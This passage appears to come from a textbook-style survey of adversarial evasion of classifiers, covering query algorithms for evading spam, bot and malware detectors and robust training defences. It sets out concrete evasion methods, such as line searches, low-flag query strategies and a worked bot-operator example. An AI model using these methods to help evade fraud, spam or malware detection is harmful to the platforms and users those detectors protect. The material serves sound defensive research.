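A* with a robustness bound requires the classifier's weights, but a spammer with a test account sees only which messages arrive. Lowd and Meek's theory covers this case. The adversary knows its own costs and starts with one blocked message and one delivered message. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any evasion, where cost here is a weighted sum of the feature changes.

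Lowd and Meek call the adversary's task adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. A family of classifiers is ACRE k-learnable if some algorithm always finds an evasion that costs at most k times the minimum, using a polynomial number of queries. The polynomial is in the number of features and the lengths of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting messages. Some families are not learnable. For example, if a classifier labels only two inputs innocent and the adversary already knows the higher-cost one, finding the other may require trying nearly every possible input.

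Linear classifiers with continuous features are learnable to within a factor of 1 + ε, for any positive ε. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Starting from the blocked input, change one feature at a time to its value in the delivered input. The change that flips the label reveals a feature that matters.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving to find an input almost exactly on the threshold.
3. Move that feature one unit further into the innocent side, then measure how far each other feature has to move to bring the input back to the threshold. This gives the relative weights.
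4. Return to the original input and change only the feature with the largest weight per unit of cost, again by halving, until the input just passes.

The bot operator can buy account age at $2 a month or likes at $1 per hundred. In the third step, the operator would learn that 133 likes make up for one month of account age. Those likes cost $1.33 instead of $2, so the operator buys only likes and finds by trial that 2,800 are enough, without ever learning the detector's scores.

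### Why yes-or-no features are harder

This method fails for words, because a spammer cannot add part of a word to reach the threshold exactly. Even finding out whether a word can affect the label can be hard. Suppose a filter gives three words 3, 5 and 9 points and blocks messages that score more than 12. A fourth word worth half a point changes the label only if the other words in the message total exactly 12, as 3 and 9 do. With many words, finding a set with the right total is the subset-sum problem. Lowd and Meek use this problem to prove that deciding whether a word can ever change the label is NP-complete.

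However, the spammer doesn't need to know every weight. If every change has the same cost, Lowd and Meek's algorithm finds an evasion with at most twice the minimum number of changes. It starts from the delivered message and repeatedly undoes a change, or replaces two changes with a different one, as long as the filter still delivers the result. It stops when no such step is left.

To see why, suppose the algorithm stops with more than twice as many changes as the best evasion. Set aside the changes that the two share, and let m be the number left in the best evasion. Together these m changes supply the rest of the score reduction needed to evade the classifier, so the strongest supplies at least 1/m of that remainder. The algorithm's evasion still has more than 2m changes, and undoing any one of them gets the message blocked. Forming m pairs from these changes leaves at least one over, so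 the pairs together supply less than the remainder, and the weakest pair supplies less than 1/m of it. The algorithm could therefore have replaced that pair with the strongest change from the best evasion, and would not have stopped.

The proof depends on all changes having equal cost. If changing one word costs 100, and changing three others together has the same effect at a cost of 1 each, the algorithm can keep the costlier change because it never replaces one change with three.

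In the Hotmail experiment, the algorithm did better than its guarantee. Its evasions typically needed 14 per cent more changes than the minimum against naive Bayes and 17 per cent more against the maximum entropy filter, and the excess never exceeded 50 per cent. The median number of queries was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maximum entropy. Using only the 1,000 most common words cut these to 25,000 and 10,000, but raised the median number of changes from 23 to 34 for naive Bayes and from 10 to 12 for maximum entropy. These figures leave out the 16 and 28 per cent of runs in which the algorithm never found a first word that mattered.

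### Beyond linear classifiers

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) studies classifiers for which either the blocked inputs or the innocent inputs form a convex set. Both sets are convex for a linear classifier. An anomaly detector that accepts everything inside a sphere has a convex innocent set.

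Suppose the blocked set is convex and cost is a weighted sum of the absolute changes to the features. The inputs that cost at most C then form a diamond around the original. With D features, the diamond has 2D corners, each reached by raising or lowering one feature as far as C allows. If the classifier blocks every corner, then by convexity it blocks the entire diamond, so the minimum cost is at least C. If any corner passes, the minimum cost is at most C.

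The adversary can therefore search along 2D lines from the original input, testing one value of C at a time and narrowing the range that contains the minimum. If this takes L rounds, the search needs at most 2DL queries. With 100 features and a minimum known to lie between $1 and $1,024, getting within 10 per cent takes seven rounds and at most 1,400 queries. The adversary doesn't need to learn the rest of the boundary. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* gives a version whose query count grows with D√L instead of DL, and proves that every algorithm needs at least D queries in the worst case.

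If the innocent set is the convex one, the diamond may touch it in the middle of a face, so testing corners is not enough. Nelson and colleagues instead sample random points from the innocent set and repeatedly cut away a part that cannot contain a lower-cost evasion. The number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, which is polynomial but still on the order of ten billion for 100 features.

The cost function matters just as much. If the blocked set is convex and cost is Euclidean distance, the region within cost C is a ball, which has no corners to test. Blocked queries guarantee only the region between them, and covering a ball closely with such a region takes a number of points that grows exponentially with D. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* proves that getting within a factor of 1 + ε can require at least

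[(1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)]^((D − 2)/2)

queries. For 100 features, that is about 10³⁷ queries to get within 10 per cent and about 1.3 million to get within a factor of two. Testing the 2D corners still guarantees a factor of √D, which is 10 in this case. The result covers the hardest convex classifiers. For a linear one, the adversary can learn the weights and calculate the Euclidean minimum directly.

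All these results assume that the classifier stays fixed and that the adversary can test any feature vector. In practice, the adversary must submit an actual email or file that meets the problem-space conditions described earlier.

### What queries cost

Counting queries treats them all alike, but a blocked query can get the sender banned. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, call queries that the classifier labels malicious "flagged" and propose measuring the cost of an attack as

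all queries × basic cost + flagged queries × extra cost of being flagged.

In tests on an image classifier, between 50 and 84 per cent of the queries made by existing label-only attacks were flagged. One reason is that the attacks use binary search to find the boundary between blocked and delivered images, and about half the images tested in that search are blocked.

The "eggs" in the title come from a puzzle about using only a few eggs to find the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. The table shows the trade-off when the threshold could lie at any of 10,000 steps.

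| Search method | Most queries needed | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | 14 | about 7 |
| Steps of 100 from the innocent side, then single steps | 200 | at most 2 |
| Single steps from the innocent side | 10,000 | at most 1 |

Attacks redesigned on this principle made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries. When the attack limited the largest change to any pixel, the trade was worthwhile: it more than halved flagged queries and required two to three and a half times as many unflagged ones. For Euclidean distance, avoiding each flagged query took far more unflagged ones. In Debenedetti and colleagues' figures, the attack with the fewest flagged queries avoided about 340 of them by making about 1.1 million more unflagged ones. That is worthwhile only if a flagged query is more than about 3,300 times as bad for the attacker as an unflagged one. They estimate from the published rules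 of two social networks that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000.

In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) object that this approach assigns almost no cost to unflagged queries, and they design searches for any cost ratio. If a flagged query costs c times as much as an unflagged one, their search tests a point 1/(c + 1) of the way into the remaining interval, starting from the innocent side. When c = 9, that point is a tenth of the way in. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in the interval, the query has a 10 per cent chance of being flagged, at a cost of 9, and a 90 per cent chance of not being flagged, at a cost of 1. Both outcomes therefore contribute the same amount, 0.9, to the expected cost.

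In theory, this lowers the expected cost relative to halving by a factor that grows with the logarithm of c. In practice, with c = 1,000, halving cost about 2.5 times as much. Salmani and colleagues also move the queries used to estimate the gradient further into the innocent region, and report total improvements of up to 40 per cent. All these tests used images. Debenedetti and colleagues found a commercial image detector much harder to evade than their research models, presumably because it accepted only whole-number pixel values, which restrict changes less than words do.

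### Rate limits and hidden scores

A limit on flagged queries restricts these searches far more than an equal limit on all queries. It especially affects an adversary who wants the minimum cost, because ruling out lower-cost evasions requires submitting inputs that get flagged. In the example with 100 features, the line search needs 200 flagged queries to raise its lower bound once. An adversary limited to ten may still find an evasion, but cannot establish that it is close to the minimum. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even the few hundred flagged queries of the redesigned attacks are more than enough to alert a defender. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest judging defences by how many flagged queries an attack needs before it succeeds.

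Rate limits don't stop an adversary who prepares the attack on a different model. In the Twitter experiment, minimum-cost evasions of the logistic regression model also fooled four other models in 38 to 74 per cent of cases. High-confidence evasions fooled them in 84 to 100 per cent. Avoiding queries therefore meant making 3.9 changes instead of 2.2, which is hardly prohibitive. The test favoured the adversary, since all five models had the same training data.

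Hiding the classifier's scores also makes the adversary's search harder. If the four-word filter returned probabilities, a spammer could test "free" alone and with each of the other words. Those four queries would reveal all three gains, and the spammer could calculate the least-cost evasion without further queries. A filter that returns only labels would return "blocked" all four times.

Another experiment by Kulynych and colleagues shows the difference on a larger scale. In it, web users evade a classifier that identifies the sites they visit from encrypted traffic. A search guided by the classifier's scores disguised all 577 traffic recordings, adding an average of 12 dummy packets to each. A random search that used only the classifier's labels succeeded almost as often but added many more packets.

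Hiding scores is therefore most useful when queries are also limited. In the Hotmail experiment, Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer, who saw only labels, typically came within 17 per cent of the minimum but needed more than 100,000 test messages.

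## Training classifiers that cost more to evade

The goal of robust training is to raise the least cost of evasion above the evasion value for as many malicious inputs as possible, without blocking more innocent ones. Smaller increases achieve little because the attacker still gains by evading. For example, if a new four-word filter raises the cost of disguising "free" from 4 to 5, a spammer with an evasion value of 6 still disguises the word, and earns 1 instead of 2.

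### Evasion rate at every cost

Robust accuracy at a single budget can hide this problem. The evasion curve is more informative because it shows, for each cost, the share of malicious inputs that the adversary can get past the classifier for that cost or less. Robust accuracy on malicious inputs at a given budget is 1 minus the height of the curve at that budget.

The table shows the curves for three four-word filters. The combined filter blocks any message that the ordinary or the aware filter would block.

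| Filter | Cost 0 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Innocent mail blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.7% | 48.2% | 48.2% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| Combined | 7.2% | 28.0% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 100% | 35% |
| Blocks "free" | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

At a budget of 4, the combined filter stops 57.6 per cent of spam and the ordinary filter stops none, so a tester who tried only that budget would report a large improvement. Against spammers with an evasion value of 6, neither filter stops any spam. At a budget of 1, which is too small to change any word, the rule that blocks "free" looks like the worst of the three.

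Curves for real models cross too. In *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained boosted trees on measurements of breast cancer cells and measured cost as the largest change to any feature. Robust training raised the average minimum cost of evasion from 0.22 to 0.44. But an adversary with a budget of 0.5 could evade the robust model on every input, whereas the ordinary model's most resistant input required a change of 0.61.

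### Retraining on evasions

The most direct defence is to show the classifier the evasions it will face. *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, by Li, Vorobeychik and Chen, gives a version that works with any learning algorithm and any model of the adversary:

1. Train a classifier on the original data.
2. For each malicious training example, compute the adversary's best evasion of the current classifier.
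3. Add the evasions that are not yet in the training set, labelled malicious.
4. Retrain, and repeat from step 2 until no new evasions appear.

When the loop stops, the training set contains the adversary's best reply to the final classifier for every malicious example. The final training loss includes these replies, along with the original examples and every earlier evasion, so it can't be lower than the loss the adversary causes on the training data.

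This guarantee holds only if the designer never removes or reweights the added examples and the real adversary responds as the model predicts. For searches that sometimes miss the optimal evasion, Li, Vorobeychik and Chen prove a weaker bound on the number of errors, which holds with high probability and includes an allowance for the misses. Neither result shows that the final classifier is close to the best possible one.

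The four-word filter shows how far off it can be. Suppose the designer can give each of the sixteen possible messages any label, minimises errors on the enlarged training set, and assumes that spammers prefer "agenda" when costs are equal.

| Round | Newly blocked messages | Innocent mail blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | those the ordinary filter blocks | 23% |
| 1 | "free, agenda, invoice"; "free, meeting, agenda"; "agenda" | 35% |
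| 2 | the last two messages with "free"; "invoice" | 52% |
| 3 | "meeting" | 64% |
| 4 | "agenda, invoice" | 72% |
| 5 | "meeting, agenda" | 80% |
| 6 | "meeting, invoice" | 92% |

The loop then stops, with a filter that blocks 93 per cent of spam and 92 per cent of innocent mail. The bound still holds, but the filter is useless because the loop counts the same spam repeatedly. Spam with none of the four words makes up 13 per cent of all spam, and it appears in the training set seven times, once unaltered and once in each of six altered forms. Exact bilevel training counts each message once, in the form the spammer would send in reply to the current filter, so it learns the rule that blocks "free".

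Li, Vorobeychik and Chen found no such harm when they tested the method on two real datasets, handwritten digits and Enron mail with 2,000 word features. The retrained classifiers were never significantly less accurate on unaltered inputs and were sometimes more accurate. The loop usually stopped after 5 to 20 rounds. The four-word filter is an unfavourable case because so much of its spam resembles innocent mail. A designer can detect the harm by measuring false alarms on untouched innocent mail after every round.

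The defence also worked under some wrong assumptions about the adversary. Retraining with one cost function protected the filter against adversaries with a different one. The researchers also replaced the optimising adversary with a model of how people in an experiment had tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. People were much less effective than the optimising attack, and retraining on the modelled changes made the filter more robust to the emails people had actually written.

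### Adversarial boosting and adversarial training

Kantchelian and colleagues built retraining into boosting. Before adding each tree, they used a fast approximate search to alter up to 28 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images, aiming to lower the model's score for the correct digit as far as possible. They trained the next tree on the original and altered images, then discarded the altered ones. Over 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million altered images, but never on more than 24,000 images at once.

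The trees had to grow to depth 6 instead of 4 to keep errors low. Test error then fell from 0.25 to 0.20 per cent, a difference of one image in 1,990. Before hardening, the boosted trees were among the easiest models to evade under all four cost measures. After hardening, evading them appeared to require changing more pixels than evading any other model compared, but under the other three measures it took smaller changes than before.

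The losses under the other measures are more certain than the gain in pixel changes. The solver did not finish on the hardened model, so that model's figures come from the best evasions found within an hour. The true minimums may be lower but not higher, and lower minimums would shrink the gain and increase the losses.

Adversarial training, the standard method for neural networks, expresses the same idea as a min-max problem. It chooses the network's weights θ to

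minimise the average over training examples of max loss(f_θ(x + δ), y), where the maximum is over all allowed changes δ.

In the inner problem, the adversary looks for the most damaging change to each example. In the outer problem, the designer adjusts the weights to reduce the resulting loss. In practice, the program attacks a small batch of examples, takes one step on the weights, and attacks the next batch from scratch. It discards old evasions, so no malicious input is counted repeatedly. But the program then has no natural stopping point, and nothing guarantees that the classifier still catches evasions from earlier steps.

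The program usually doesn't solve the inner problem exactly either. A weak attack underestimates the worst loss, and the network may become resistant to that attack without becoming costlier to evade. The outer problem is also hard, because a network's loss has many local minimums. Yadav and colleagues derive an approximate version for kernel machines that is convex only when there are two classes, in which case every local minimum is also a global one.

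### Trees that take account of costs

Adversarial training requires a fast attack, and the exact attack on trees can take up to an hour per input. Chen and colleagues therefore put the adversary into the choice of each test in a tree. Ordinary training picks the feature and threshold that best separate the classes. If I is the set of examples that reach a test, and I_L and I_R are the sets sent left and right, it maximises

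s(I) − s(I_L, I_R),

where s measures how mixed the classes are.

In the robust version, the designer first specifies how far an adversary could afford to lower or raise each feature, say by l and h. An example within that distance of the threshold could end up on either side. Training then maximises

s(I) − max s(I_L′, I_R′),

where the maximum is over all ways of assigning the uncertain examples. With u uncertain examples there are 2ᵘ ways, so the algorithm takes them one at a time and puts each on the side that makes the split worse.

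In the paper's illustration, an ordinary threshold separates six examples perfectly, but the adversary can move two of them across it, leaving four correctly classified. A threshold placed in a wider gap classifies five correctly, with or without an attack.

To test the algorithm by itself, Chen and colleagues first allowed the same change to every feature. The table shows the average minimum change needed to evade boosted trees, on a scale from 0 to 1.

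| Data | Minimum change, ordinary | Minimum change, robust | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.219 | 0.441 | 97.8% | 99.3% |
| RNA sequences | 0.034 | 0.066 | 96.5% | 89.6% |
| Engine misfires | 0.027 | 0.046 | 97.9% | 93.7% |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.061 | 0.332 | 99.3% | 98.6% |

On the RNA data, the false-alarm rate also rose, from 2.6 to 7.4 per cent. On the misfire data, robust training nearly quadrupled the minimum change needed to evade a random forest, but the forest had mostly stopped predicting the less common class. Its accuracy was 92.3 per cent on a test set in which 90.5 per cent of examples belong to the more common class. A classifier that always gives the same answer is impossible to evade, so a higher evasion cost means little unless the classifier still distinguishes the classes.

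Chen and colleagues trained detectors of spam links on Twitter to account for how much each feature costs an attacker to change. They rated the cost of raising and lowering each of 25 features as negligible, low, medium or high. For example, a spammer can lengthen the geographical route of a link's redirections at negligible cost, but shortening it is expensive. The best of 19 models raised the minimum total cost of evasion 10.6 times compared with ordinary training. The method could also give higher accuracy and fewer false alarms than an earlier robust method that treated all features alike. Assuming a more powerful adversary during training generally reduced accuracy and did not always raise the cost of evasion.

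The figure of 10.6 depends on the cost ratings. The test adversary's weights were based on the same ratings used in training, so the experiment does not show what happens when the designer has ranked the costs wrongly.

### Training on money costs and gains

Kireev and colleagues train neural networks against an adversary with a financial budget. Their first objective is the min-max problem above, where the change can cost at most ε dollars. Their second replaces this fixed limit with the per-input budget described earlier, which is the adversary's gain minus the profit margin it demands. With a margin of zero, they train the classifier against changes costing up to $50 for a $50 fraud and up to $2,000 for a $2,000 fraud. With a uniform budget of $50, an adversary could still profit by spending $51 to disguise the larger fraud.

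Searching for real evasions takes thousands of model queries per input, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. Kireev and colleagues therefore let categories vary continuously during training. If switching devices costs at least $2, the training attack may move halfway to another device for $1. This relaxed cost never exceeds the real one, so the training attack can choose from every change the adversary could afford, along with many impossible ones.

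They compare their defences with a much simpler one, which masks every feature the adversary can change. The table gives accuracy without an attack.

| Data | All features | Changeable features masked | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% | 56.6% |
| Card payments | 75.5% | 68.5% | 50.0% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% | 50.1% |

For Twitter bots, masking gives complete protection against the assumed adversary and loses 0.2 points of accuracy, so adversarial training adds nothing. For payments and loans, masking lowers accuracy substantially, so another defence could do better.

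On those two datasets, training with a uniform budget was effective against adversaries with that budget or less. If the designer assumed a budget of 10 and the adversary had 1,000, the adversary made a high profit. On the payment data, training for a budget of 30 reduced accuracy so much that masking was the better choice.

Training with a uniform budget did worst against adversaries who spend more on more valuable inputs. On the loan data, it barely reduced such an adversary's profit, and a budget of 4,000 increased it. Training on gains protected against both kinds of adversary. In one test on the loan data, it cut the attack success rate by 40 per cent without affecting accuracy, although that result assumes an adversary who wants a profit of at least $1 million. Kireev and colleagues recommend training on gains when the designer doesn't know which kind of adversary to expect.

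### Removing the cheap moves

A monotone classifier discards less information than masking, which ignores changeable features entirely. Its suspicion score can rise but never fall when the adversary adds something to an input. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work by Incer and colleagues, who trained monotone classifiers for settings in which adding to an input is much cheaper than removing from it. If the adversary can only add, every malicious input that the classifier blocks stays blocked whatever the adversary's budget, and there is no need to search for evasions.

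Under this rule, no word in a linear filter can count as evidence that a message is legitimate, so "meeting", "agenda" and "invoice" no longer affect the result. The best monotone four-word filter is the familiar rule that blocks mail containing "free". It classifies about 80 per cent of unaltered mail correctly, compared with 83.1 per cent for the ordinary filter, but its evasion curve stays at 20 per cent. An attacker can still defeat it by replacing "free" with "complimentary".

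In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues look for conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the attack. In a malicious PDF, a conserved feature might be the part of the file's structure that launches a script. For spam, Tong and colleagues suggest the presence of a link or an attachment.

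Tong and colleagues found 8 conserved features among the 6,087 used by SL2013, a detector of malicious PDFs. A detector using only those 8 resisted every attempt by EvadeML, an attack that edits real files and checks in an isolated test environment that they still do harm. But it was less accurate on unmodified files. At a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent, it missed 11 per cent of malicious files, which Tong and colleagues consider impractical.

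Standard statistical feature selection does not find the conserved features. When the researchers limited a linear model to 8 features, only 3 of those it selected were conserved, and the model was easy to evade. Many features that strongly indicate malice, such as a missing author name, result from attackers' laziness and are easy to change. Conserved features may also be common in innocent files, so statistical selection can overlook them.

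### Certificates for discrete changes

A certificate is a proof that no evasion exists within a stated set of changes. If a spammer can add at most k words, a linear filter is certain to block the message exactly when the k largest gains add up to less than the gap, so checking takes one sum. In the four-word filter, the largest gain is 2.20 and the gap for "free" is 2.85, so no single added word can get the message past the filter. The two largest gains add up to 3.99, which exceeds the gap, so there is no certificate for two words.

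For more complicated classifiers, a designer can build in a certificate by voting. The classifier sees only k of the n features, chosen at random, with the rest blanked out. The filter repeats this many times and takes the majority verdict. If a spammer changes r features, only the votes that include at least one of them can change, and their share is

1 − [(n − k)(n − k − 1) … (n − k − r + 1)] / [n(n − 1) … (n − r + 1)].

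With 50 features, 5 of them visible in each vote and 2 changed, 19.2 per cent of the votes include at least one changed feature. A message that at least 69.3 per cent of the votes classify as malicious will therefore stay blocked whichever two features the spammer changes. If every change costs at least 2 and evasion is worth 6, the spammer gains nothing by making more than two changes, so the certificate covers every worthwhile evasion.

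This is a discrete relative of randomised smoothing. Its guarantee applies to one input at a time and holds with a chosen level of confidence, because the filter estimates the shares from a sample. A classifier that uses only 5 of 50 features may be less accurate than one that uses them all. The certificate covers any change to the listed features, but not changes to how the filter computes them. If an input can't be certified, an evasion may or may not exist. For a set of malicious inputs, certificates therefore give an upper limit on the evasion curve, and successful attacks give a lower limit.

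### Does training on unrealistic changes help?

Most of these methods train on altered feature vectors, many of which match no real object. In principle this does no harm if the allowed changes include every realistic one, because a classifier that withstands all the allowed changes also withstands the realistic ones. The approach can fail if the allowed changes leave out some realistic ones, or if the impossible changes make the training problem too hard.

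Tong and colleagues tested this by retraining PDF detectors in different ways and attacking them with EvadeML. The table gives the percentage of 100 malicious files that the attack failed to disguise.

| Detector | No retraining | Retrained on any feature changes | Same, with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16 | 62 | 87 | 96 |
| Hidost | 2 | 70 | 100 | 98 |
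| PDFRate, numeric features | 2 | 100 | – | 96 |
| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100 | 100 | 100 | not needed |

Training SL2013 and Hidost, which use a file's structure, against attacks that could change any feature gave only partial protection. Keeping a few conserved features unchanged in those attacks closed most or all of the remaining gap and reduced the loss of accuracy on ordinary files. This is probably because unrestricted attacks delete the features that make a file dangerous, so the detector has to learn to flag vectors that describe harmless files.

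A detector retrained on one real attack can still fail against another. Most of the detectors retrained with EvadeML failed completely against MalGAN, an attack that adds features chosen by a neural network, while those retrained with conserved features stopped it every time. The researchers also built an attack that hides conserved features from PDFRate by exploiting a flaw in how the program reads files. It always defeated the detector that used only conserved features. The detector retrained on feature changes with those features held fixed still stopped 98 per cent of the attacks, evidently because it had learned to use other features as well.

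*On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) covers text classification, botnet detection and malware. It finds that training on unrealistic examples, which are quick to compute, can protect against realistic attacks, but only under specific conditions. Such training also helped in the payment experiment, where Kireev and colleagues trained on impossible inputs partway between two devices and then tested on feasible changes. Training on unrealistic examples is therefore a reasonable first attempt where realistic attacks are slow to compute, but only testing against a realistic attack can show whether it has worked.

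### Benchmarks for tabular defences

Experiments with different data and attacks are hard to compare. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and Ghamizi (2024) set up a common test of more than 200 neural networks in five applications from finance, healthcare and security. They adapted seven defences from computer vision and attacked every model with CAA, the combination of gradient and genetic search described earlier.

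Djilani and colleagues used three of the benchmark's datasets to test defences for tabular foundation models. Ordinary adversarial training adjusts such a model's weights. Their alternative, which worked better, leaves the weights unchanged and replaces the labelled examples given to the model with altered versions that have the correct labels. On loan applications, it raised one model's robust accuracy from 9.9 per cent to as much as 41.2 per cent, but STG, a conventional network, reached 81.5 per cent after adversarial training.

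Djilani and colleagues calculate that last figure only on the critical class, here the applications that the lender should reject. Without adversarial training, STG identified 66 per cent of these applications before any attack. With adversarial training, it identified more than that even under attack, so it must be rejecting more applications overall, probably including good ones. A lender who rejected everyone would score 100 per cent, so robust accuracy on malicious inputs is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate.

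Averaging over attacks can mislead in a different way. Silva and colleagues tested their network-traffic classifier with four attacks that kept to the data's constraints, and computed a robustness score from 0 to 100. The average score was 65, which counts as robust on their scale, but the score for the most effective attacks alone was 13. One of the four attacks failed on every input, which raised the average. Another, A2PM, reduced accuracy from 99.3 to 11.3 per cent in less than a fifth of a second.
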